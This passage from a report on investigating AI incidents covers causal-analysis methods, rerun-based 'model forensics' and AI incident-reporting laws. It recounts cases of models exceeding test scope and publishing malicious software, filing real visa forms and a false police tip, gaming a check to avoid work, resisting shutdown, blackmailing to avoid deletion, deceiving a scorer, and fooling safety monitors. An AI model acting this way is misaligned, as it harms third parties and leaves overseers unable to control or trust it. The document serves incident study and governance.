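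A CAST investigator would see from this that the warnings never reached the people who could have changed the ampoules. The remedies would include a route for reports from the ward to the pharmacy. Neither five-whys team would have thought of that, because each was tracing a chain of events, and the lack of a reporting route is not an event.

The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) began in health care and focuses more on work on the ward. It has six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the internal environment, the organisation, and the external environment. In the ampoule case, an investigator might note an experienced nurse ten hours into a shift (person), three injections to prepare at once (task), two similar ampoules (tools), a dim medicine room (internal environment), one nurse covering for a colleague (organisation), and a national shortage that forced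 the change of supplier (external environment).

A list like that explains little until the investigator works out how the items affected one another. The dim light had done no harm for years because the old ampoules had caps of different colours. Staff could probably have told the new ampoules apart under the pharmacy's bright lamps. The danger arose only from the new ampoules and the dim light together, so the hospital could reduce the risk by changing either one. The team might also discover that a colleague had turned the lights down so that patients could sleep, and that brighter lights would keep them awake.

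CAST seems the better fit for many AI incidents inside a developer, such as the one at OpenAI, where much depended on what each team knew and who could halt a test. Explaining why the model itself behaved as it did would require different causal methods.

All three methods require judgement. Two investigators can draw different control structures, just as two teams can ask different whys, although readers can spot omissions more easily in a large diagram than in a series of whys. The systems methods also take more time and skill than the five whys, which has recently proved important in English hospitals.

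### England drops the requirement

From 2010, the Serious Incident Framework required NHS organisations in England to investigate every incident that met its criteria, normally by root-cause analysis and within 60 working days. *Closing investigations*, a study of the framework's effects, notes that the criteria ran to almost two pages and focused on how harmful the outcome was. Researchers interviewed staff in six NHS organisations and found that the emphasis on closing cases and grading harm often got in the way of learning (summarised by Patient Safety Learning, 2025).

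NHS England published its replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), in August 2022. It became compulsory for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, from autumn 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026). Trusts no longer have to investigate every harmful incident or use root-cause analysis. Each trust writes a plan listing the problems it will study in depth, and it can review others more lightly, for example through a structured discussion among the staff involved. For full investigations, the framework's toolkit recommends SEIPS.

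This gives investigators more time for each case, but some families will not get an investigation they would have had before. The Response Study, a national evaluation of the framework, identified fairness as a possible problem from the start.

*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from before and after the change at one large mental health trust. The trust completed 28 major investigations under the old rules in the year to January 2023, and seven under the new rules in the year to January 2025. The researchers scored all seven new reports and a random seven of the old ones from 0 to 2 on eight measures of quality.

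The average score rose from 1.09 to 1.73. The new reports were clearly better at involving patients, families and staff and at looking beyond individuals. They also contained 135 recommendations, compared with 57 in the old reports. But 89% of the new recommendations were administrative, the weakest of three categories, compared with 82% of the old ones. Only one of the 135 was to remove a hazard or replace it with something safer. Under both systems, the most common type of recommendation was for staff to follow an existing policy or standard.

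The comparison is small, and the two sets of incidents differed. All seven new reports concerned suspected suicides or other non-accidental deaths and homicides, while the old ones also covered a medication error and an assault, for which a physical remedy may be easier to find. The scoring tool favoured the new reports because it was designed for systems-based investigations. Even so, the seven new reports averaged 19 recommendations each, which is worrying in a health service that already receives more advice than it can act on. The trust's new reports explained incidents much better than the old ones did, but their recommendations were much the same.

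## How can investigators find out why an AI system acted as it did?

Investigators can often rerun an AI model's decision under changed conditions. If the developer has kept the model and the transcript, they can load the transcript up to a chosen moment, change one thing in it, and let the model continue from there, hundreds of times if necessary. Accidents in refineries and hospitals cannot be rerun this way. At Texas City, for example, investigators could not put the operator back at his panel with a working gauge and watch whether he opened the valve.

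Investigation is also harder because a model given the same task twice may do different things. The software picks each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on a hacking exercise it had given to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Someone who watched only four of those runs, picked at random, would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the nine.

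Investigators can read a model's written reasoning as they would a witness statement, but it may omit what caused the action. The cause may also lie in training that ended months earlier. By the time anyone investigates, the developer may have updated the model or withdrawn it, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Three kinds of cause, and the records they need

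*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. It draws on "human factors" methods from other industries, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes running from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data, the feedback and methods that shaped the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every task), and the scaffolding (ordinary code that passes inputs to the model and carries out its commands). In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Even with all its own records, the company could conclude only that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial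 alone, might have caused the problem together.

Contextual factors are how someone worded the particular task, which tools the agent had for it, and what information it could reach. For example, a customer-service agent might give a buyer useless general advice because a limit on requests blocked its access to the order history.

The third group, cognitive errors, covers faults in what the agent did with its inputs. An agent can overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly between options, or carry out a sound choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for visible faults in behaviour and do not claim that the agent has a human-like mind.

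Each group needs different evidence.

| Record | What it contains | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, pages and files the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and the time of each | All three groups |
| System documentation and access | Training data and methods, logs of recent changes, the exact version and settings, and access to the model itself | Mainly system factors; the version, settings and access also make reruns possible |
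| Tool information | What each tool could do, its permissions, its state before and after, and any errors | Contextual factors |

Some of this can go into every incident report, such as the exact model version and a description of the tools. Developers would keep the sensitive parts, including full logs, and hand them over if investigators asked. But developers don't keep logs indefinitely. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Some customers had contracts under which developers stored nothing. If a customer notices harm after ten weeks, the best evidence may already be gone, which is one argument for a legal duty to preserve it.

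To show what investigators lose without such records, Ezell and colleagues applied their scheme to a flaw that researchers had found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A hostile email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public information was not enough to tell whether the assistant had failed to recognise the email's instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. Better detection could help with the first fault but not the second.

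The framework is a good list of evidence to collect, but it offers little help in choosing between explanations. Its third heading is a little misleading, because "errors" there include an agent that manipulates a customer into buying something. An investigator who files that case under the same heading as a misread web page has skipped the hardest question, which is why the agent acted as it did. AI Investigations' practical guide, *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, puts classification at the end of an investigation, since at the start nobody may know whether an agent acted on its own, did what a malicious user wanted, or was attacked.

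A second gap is that the framework's three groups don't cover supervision or the organisation around the agent. The paper cites a scheme for classifying the causes of aviation accidents that has levels for both. Someone who used only this framework could explain an incident fully, in its own terms, without learning who had approved the test. Investigators therefore need to use a method such as CAST or AcciMap alongside it.

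### Where the behaviour came from

METR published its own framework on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, the investigations of the worst ones.

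The framework divides the questions into two groups, scope and origin. Scope covers which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards running, and how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident. It also includes whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether separate copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Origin covers whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

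Investigators can answer most of the questions about scope from a transcript, but it can't show what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and it contains almost nothing about training. METR therefore asks that investigators also be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should get complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked, and be free to interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data with an AI classifier, a model instructed to flag a given kind of behaviour, and count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

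For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining the model without some of the suspect data. If the behaviour disappears, that data was probably part of the cause. Retraining would provide the most direct evidence of the behaviour's origin, but it would also be the most expensive method. Most investigators could not train a leading model from scratch, so they would probably have to repeat only a late stage of training, or use a smaller model and hope that the result also applied to the larger one.

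METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that narrower ones could publish basic facts sooner. Its own investigators spent six days at OpenAI on an investigation of the narrower kind.

### Mistake or violation?

Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors its actions. If it was trying to speed up a slow program, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them would probably prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter too, and the developer would need far stronger measures.

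*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* starts from this example and calls the work of deciding between such explanations "model forensics". It classes a harmful action as misalignment if the system knew that the action went against the user's intent and proceeded anyway, and as a mistake if the system did harm without realising it. Because words like "knew" are awkward to apply to a model, the essay treats a motive as any simple factor that helps to explain what a model does across many situations.

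Investigators first read the transcript, including the model's written reasoning, to find possible explanations. They then work out how the model would behave under each explanation if one feature of the situation changed, make that change, and rerun the model many times.

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital is testing an agent in a practice copy of its prescribing system. One night the agent enters a prescription in the real system, which looks identical to the copy. Investigators rerun the agent from the moment before that entry, 200 times with the original screen and 200 times with an added line that reads "live system, real patients".

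| | Screen as it was | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Result A | Agent enters the prescription in 60 of 200 reruns (30%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Result B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |

In Result A the rate falls by 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The agent had probably mistaken one system for the other, and the hospital should make the two systems look different. In Result B the rate falls by two points, with a margin of about nine. The added line made little or no difference, which is evidence against confusion as the cause.

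Result B still does not prove a violation. The agent may have overlooked the line, so investigators would check whether its reasoning mentions it. Or the agent may have treated the prescription as wanted in either system, and investigators could test this by adding an explicit ban on live entries. Result A doesn't clear the agent either, since 3% of a hospital's prescriptions would affect many patients. Neither result can establish what happened that night, because reruns show how often the agent makes a live entry, and the incident was a single run. The number of reruns also matters. With ten in each column, Result A would be roughly three entries against none, a difference that chance could easily produce.

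*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a real investigation of the same kind. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic error check to software that contained many errors. The model was supposed to fix these errors before saving its work. In 13% of runs it found a way to save without fixing them, and its reasoning often included remarks that the repairs would be a lot of work.

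The model cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as it should have if it was avoiding work. When asked about the situation as an outsider, it never advised leaving the errors alone, though a model that had misunderstood the task should sometimes have done so. The researchers therefore concluded that the shortcut was intentional. They then let the model choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. A model that was hiding something should have preferred a narrow review after cheating, but this model showed no such preference. The researchers called the result real laziness without substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong, since the model might have recognised the choice as a test.

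Anthropic used reruns to investigate a much more serious case, one of the four incidents that METR is investigating. During a hacking exercise that was supposed to be offline, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and real systems installed it. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognized that the systems were real, researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in its reasoning about 1% of the time.

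The researchers then went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the network was real. The share of reruns in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of reruns with or without the signs. This is Result B, with the advantage that the model's reasoning showed it had registered the change. The model dropped its original course of action in every rerun only when it was told outright that the system was on the public internet.

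Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns. When the reminder came three steps earlier, it stopped in only 40%. The researchers suspect that the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it read slightly earlier. Investigators could not have learned this from the transcript alone. The finding means that a warning at the start of a task of 10 or more hours may do very little.

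Anthropic was studying its own model, and its researchers list several limits on the method. Edited transcripts never match the real environment exactly, and each rerun starts from whatever the model did before the chosen point. But the company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on the analysis. An investigation body should expect at least the transcript and access to the model, since it can't rerun the transcript without the model.

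*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of alarming AI behaviour that, it argues, proved to have a benign explanation when examined more closely. In one, researchers had observed models disabling a mechanism that would shut them down partway through some mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. The models turned out to have conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Once researchers made clear which instruction took priority, the behaviour stopped.

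Ten cases chosen to make a point can't establish a rate, and whether at least one of them is "benign" depends heavily on how the word is defined. In that case, an earlier Claude model took overly aggressive steps to finish its tasks, which the essay attributes to excessive zeal for the user's goals. In September, Anthropic classed reckless actions by the same model as a form of misalignment. The two accounts may agree entirely on what the model did. An investigation body would have to define its terms before it started, or readers would interpret its verdict according to their own definitions.

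Developers also have an interest in concluding that the system made a mistake, because a mistake is cheaper to fix than a misaligned model and less embarrassing to announce. Researchers who have spent years warning about misalignment may be too ready to find it. Publishing the predictions before running the tests would help reduce both biases.

### Is reproducing a behaviour the same as explaining it?

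A critic could object that an investigator who uses model forensics to make a model misbehave again has shown only that it can misbehave, not why it did. Similarly, if a car skids on the same bend every time it rains, a driver can reproduce the skid without knowing anything about tyres.

Changing one feature at a time partly answers the objection, because it shows what the behaviour depends on. The same essay cites an experiment that staged a situation in which Claude Opus 4.1 could blackmail someone to avoid being deleted. One version of the prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with that instruction and 18% without it. For a safety investigator, the instruction counts as a cause because removing it prevented most of the blackmail. But the experiment did not show why one sentence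 has such an effect, or why the model sometimes resorted to blackmail without it.

Those questions lead back to training, where there is much less evidence. Anthropic searched its production models and training data, back to the Claude 4 series, for the source of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that training had not directly rewarded them. Adding more alignment training reduced the behaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause, even though it held every record and could run any experiment its resources allowed. This is consistent with the last section's criticisms of root causes, and an outside body with less access should not promise to do better.

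Researchers can also look inside the model, using tools that translate its internal activity into words. The tools provided weak evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes expressed more confidence in writing than its internal activity reflected. Anthropic warns that one of the tools can produce fabricated details, and its researchers still trust the model's written reasoning and answers to questions more, mainly because they have more experience interpreting them. This preference is odd, since the written reasoning had initially misled the company in this case.

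The objection is stronger against full simulations. Anthropic built an imitation of the Mythos 5 exercise and found that the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their 30% may therefore reflect recklessness, correct judgement or a mixture of the two, and nobody can find out which by testing the models on a real company.

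Investigators need a fuller explanation for some recommendations than for others. A developer can stop the same exercise from reaching the internet again by cutting the connection, without knowing why the model misbehaved. But anyone deciding whether the same model should handle a bank's payments needs to know whether the behaviour is limited to hacking exercises or would occur elsewhere. A report should therefore state separately what triggered the behaviour, what it depended on, and how it arose in training, with the evidence for each, although the origin in training will often be unknown.

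### Twenty visa applications

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of action that nobody at the company wanted. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It said that some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, that it had told each agency and briefed the White House, and that the real-world impact was minimal.

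Reporters supplied some of the missing details. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported 20 temporary visa applications on the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them when reviewers found them. A different model had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reported that the visa applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load.

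*AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the New York Times as describing the agents as "acting on their own". The model erred in the sense that it sent a government department forms that no applicant had asked for. Investigators could easily stop at that finding, which would lead to more training for the model and perhaps a stricter instruction, much as hospitals retrain a nurse after a mistake.

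Investigators could rerun the agents' transcripts from the moment the practice site failed, once with the original error and once with a message that the exercise was over. If the agents submitted almost nothing after the second message, they had probably thought the live site was the one they were meant to use. Investigators would first have to build an imitation of the State Department's website, since a rerun on the real one would file more applications. They would also want to know how many tests had run each month. The rise from one filing in May to 19 in August would not show that the agents' behaviour had worsened if the company had also run 19 times as many tests.

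Investigators cannot answer some questions about the test's design by rerunning it. One is whether anyone had decided what should happen if the practice environment failed to load, which is an ordinary fault. The software could have stopped the test, but the agents apparently still had a form to fill in and nowhere safe to do it. Investigators would also ask whether the scoring gave credit for submitting a form but none for stopping to report a fault, because such a test rewards the harmful action. This kind of problem was already known by August, after OpenAI's experience with unsolvable tasks.

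Investigators would next examine the agents' permissions. The agents could reach the open web, though the practice sites were presumably meant to make that unnecessary. In the test that produced the police tip, the model had to carry out tasks on various websites and was forbidden to create accounts or make purchases, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers thought of. If the visa tests used a similar list, investigators would want to know its exact wording, who had approved it, and whether anyone had proposed allowing the agent to send data only to sites on an approved list.

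The dates suggest that monitoring deserves the closest look. The first of the 20 visa applications was filed in May. Anthropic disclosed the first three hacking incidents on 30 July, and its agents filed the other 19 applications in the month after that. On 31 August, Anthropic described improvements to its containment and monitoring. On 9 September, it reported a clean result from its wider scan, which had included many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It told US officials about the visa applications in early October.

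These statements are consistent, because the scan's result covered only incidents as severe as the hacking ones, and the company considers the form submissions much less severe. But the scan may have missed the visa transcripts, or it may have flagged them and someone judged them unimportant. These failures of detection and judgement need different remedies. A monitor designed to detect agents breaking out of a closed environment might well miss an agent that used an open browser to send a form. According to Izvestia Ukraine, the police tip came to light only in late September, when staff rechecked test results. The police called the delay in telling them unacceptable.

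Deadlines are the hardest level for outsiders to see. Someone inside the company would know whether the evaluations had to finish before a model's release, whether staff had noticed the failed practice sites but lacked time to repair them, and who could have postponed the work. A transcript of an agent's run would not contain this information, so investigators would have to get it from interviews, planning documents and staff messages, as the Chemical Safety Board did when it investigated why Texas City had no second operator.

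*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went beyond retraining and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Like a physical guard, this should work whatever the agents were doing and why. But it doesn't protect a customer whose agent meets a broken page and still has access to the open web, so it is still worth finding out why the model behaved as it did.

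Public reports of the case disagree about which models were involved. Izvestia Ukraine attributes both the visa applications and the police tip to Claude Haiku 4.5, while EconoTimes reports that two different models were involved. The exact model version is among the first things Ezell and colleagues want in an incident report, because others need it to check whether the same model has done the same thing elsewhere.

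### When the evidence is too large to read

Anthropic scanned for further hacking incidents in two stages. It first searched all 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. It then used Claude to review those. A person working full time would need about 75 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each. An investigation body that uses AI to review transcripts needs to know how often the AI is wrong.

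Investigators can check for missed incidents by reading a random sample of transcripts by hand, which works well for common incidents but badly for rare ones. If they read 3,000 of the transcripts that the first stage had passed over and found no incidents, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one. Among some 472 million transcripts, about 470,000 could still contain an incident.

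A better test is to hide known cases among the records being searched and count how many the AI finds. Anthropic's wider scan passed a small version of this test when it found the four known incidents again. Four cases are too few to estimate a miss rate, and the company had these cases in mind when it designed the search. Investigators could write a few hundred varied examples, including dull ones like a form sent to the wrong website, and have someone outside the search team insert them.

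AI readers can also be misled by what they read. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring. METR's investigators similarly worried about summaries that adopted the point of view of the agent under investigation. One precaution is to have a second AI reader judge the actions without seeing the reasoning, and to send every disagreement between the two readers to a person.

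The same weakness affects rerun experiments, because a model usually scores the results. Researchers at Anthropic designed their scoring instructions and read flagged results, but could not check every score by hand. They trust comparisons between two conditions more than any single rate, since a scorer that is too strict will usually be too strict in both. In the constructed hospital example, a faulty scorer might turn 30% and 3% into 40% and 4%, and the conclusion would still hold. But if the scorer reacted to the words "live system" themselves, the conclusion would no longer hold, so investigators should hide each rerun's condition from the scorer.

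## Which AI incidents should be investigated, and who would know of them?

An investigation body can investigate only the incidents it hears about. Companies must report serious accidents to the US Chemical Safety Board, but that requirement took 30 years to establish. Congress told the Board in 1990 to write a reporting rule. The Board relied largely on news reports until February 2019, when environmental groups won a lawsuit and a federal judge gave it a year to issue one.

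Under the resulting rule, in force since March 2020, a site's owner or operator must report an accidental release within eight hours if it kills someone, puts someone in hospital as an inpatient, or causes at least $1 million in property damage. The report needs only basic facts, such as the chemical, the time and the number of casualties, so a company can file it before anyone knows the cause.

The 1990 law also requires the Board to investigate every release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. With 42 staff, it can't investigate them all, and in fiscal 2025 it sent teams to only 5% of the 120 reported incidents.

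HSSIB, England's hospital safety investigator, chooses cases based on harm, how widespread the problem is, any link to health inequalities and the chance of improvement. It can therefore take up a problem that has hurt few people so far, whereas a chemical leak that injures nobody and causes little damage does not have to be reported to the Board.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must report any "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reproduce the definition, which has four parts:

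- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This part excludes evaluations designed to provoke such deception.

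The threshold for "catastrophic" is very high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

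New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. An earlier version set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version uses California's definition. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public records law will not cover the reports. An Illinois law due to take effect at the same time also allows 72 hours and uses essentially the same definition.

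The European Union's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident", and sets a lower threshold. An incident qualifies if an AI system directly or indirectly led to even one death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

Two parts of the Act rely on this definition. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place. After learning of an incident, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must notify a national authority within two days if infrastructure was disrupted, 10 days if someone died, and 15 days in most other cases. It must then investigate its own system, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system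 in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, a sensible rule that the American laws lack.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act probably requires hardly anyone to report incidents yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until those duties apply, it is hard to say which systems Article 73 covers.

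Article 55, which is in force, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets the same deadlines as Article 73 and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code also calls for a root-cause analysis and any related data on near misses.

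| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for first report | Who must investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Safety Board rule | In force | 8 hours | The Board, in principle |
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nobody |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Nobody |
| EU, Article 73 | Depends on postponed rules for high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | The provider |
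| EU, Article 55 and code of practice | In force, but the code is voluntary | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The developer |

None of the AI laws makes outside investigation routine. The chemical rule also has the strictest time limit, although a chemical leak is usually easier to notice than a misbehaving AI agent.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The answer in California was apparently no. Officials there said the attack fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

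They were probably right about most of the definition. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The part about deception is closer to being met. The agents had worked together to deceive a test's scoring system, and the exception for tests of deception arguably doesn't apply because this was a hacking test. But lawyers could dispute whether a scoring system is one of a developer's "controls or monitoring", and whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to answer both questions, and if it answers no, the state may never hear of the incident.

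Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the year's breakouts clearly met the threshold in the state laws. An investigation body will therefore learn very little from reports made under these laws, however short the reporting deadline.

OpenAI notified the EU, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers an attack that caused no death, injury, infrastructure failure or serious damage to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act also exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI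 model, but some ran on a released one.

The uncertainty has already affected another case, a later security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company must report it.

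The EU can at least ask AI companies about incidents. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. According to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, so it wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about the three organisations its models had broken into. Because the Office is a regulator, a company will answer its questions with possible penalties in mind.

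### The American federal process

No federal law in the United States generally requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes other laws that cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. A developer that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no data leaks, no investor loses money and no consumer is harmed.

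Anthropic's visa applications prompted the government to act. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

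Michael was still working on common reporting procedures with the companies in mid-November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reported that the task force had by then softened its approach, advising agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage them to come forward. In early December six companies set dates for other commitments under an accord with the White House, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor may find incidents that a company has missed, but reporting to the government still seems to depend on the company's willingness.

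The day after the task force's first meeting, the government's standards institute (NIST), its electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and its civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the most useful part of the federal effort so far. It lists ten voluntary practices, from preparing for an incident to sharing information about it publicly. Under these practices, developers would score the severity of incidents, keep evidence, give outsiders a way to report problems to them, and notify the government.

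It also defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, and whether it happens in development, evaluation or ordinary use. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

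The Hugging Face attack easily meets this definition. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident too, since the model was told to fill in a practice form and submitted a real one. But the definition covers only agents that overstep. In the invented hospital case, the dosing tool stayed within its task and gave a dangerous answer because a data link had failed, so it would not count as a control incident, even with lasting brain damage to a patient. A body that investigates AI incidents in general would need a second criterion based on harm.

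### Who notices?

Almost all these rules rely on the developer to notice an incident, recognise it as serious and report it. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that rogue agents had breached, and the developers themselves.

Developers have sometimes been slow to report incidents, as in two cases that Fischer and Presta describe. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own inquiry first. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Under the eight-hour rule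 for chemical accidents, neither company could have waited for complete findings.

A short reporting deadline does not help if nobody has detected the incident. Anthropic's model sent a false homicide tip in July, but the company did not find it until late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour limit starting at discovery might have saved some days, but most of the delay came before discovery.

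Other people therefore need a way to report incidents. In a study cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from anyone with relevant knowledge, and a simple channel for the public. It observes that health care's reliance on voluntary reports left incidents unrecorded and produced data that nobody could compare.

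Outside reports matter most when no large developer is monitoring how a model is used. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When someone runs such a model on their own machine, no developer collects transcripts. The victim, or a security firm the victim hires, would probably see the harm first and might not know that an AI caused it.

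Even with a known product, responsibility can be unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need work. In the dosing case, the hospital would know about the bleed and the vendor would know about the update, but the developer of the underlying model might know about neither. If a rule required each of them to report what it knew, there would be some duplicate reports, which an investigation body could merge.

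### Near misses and events in testing

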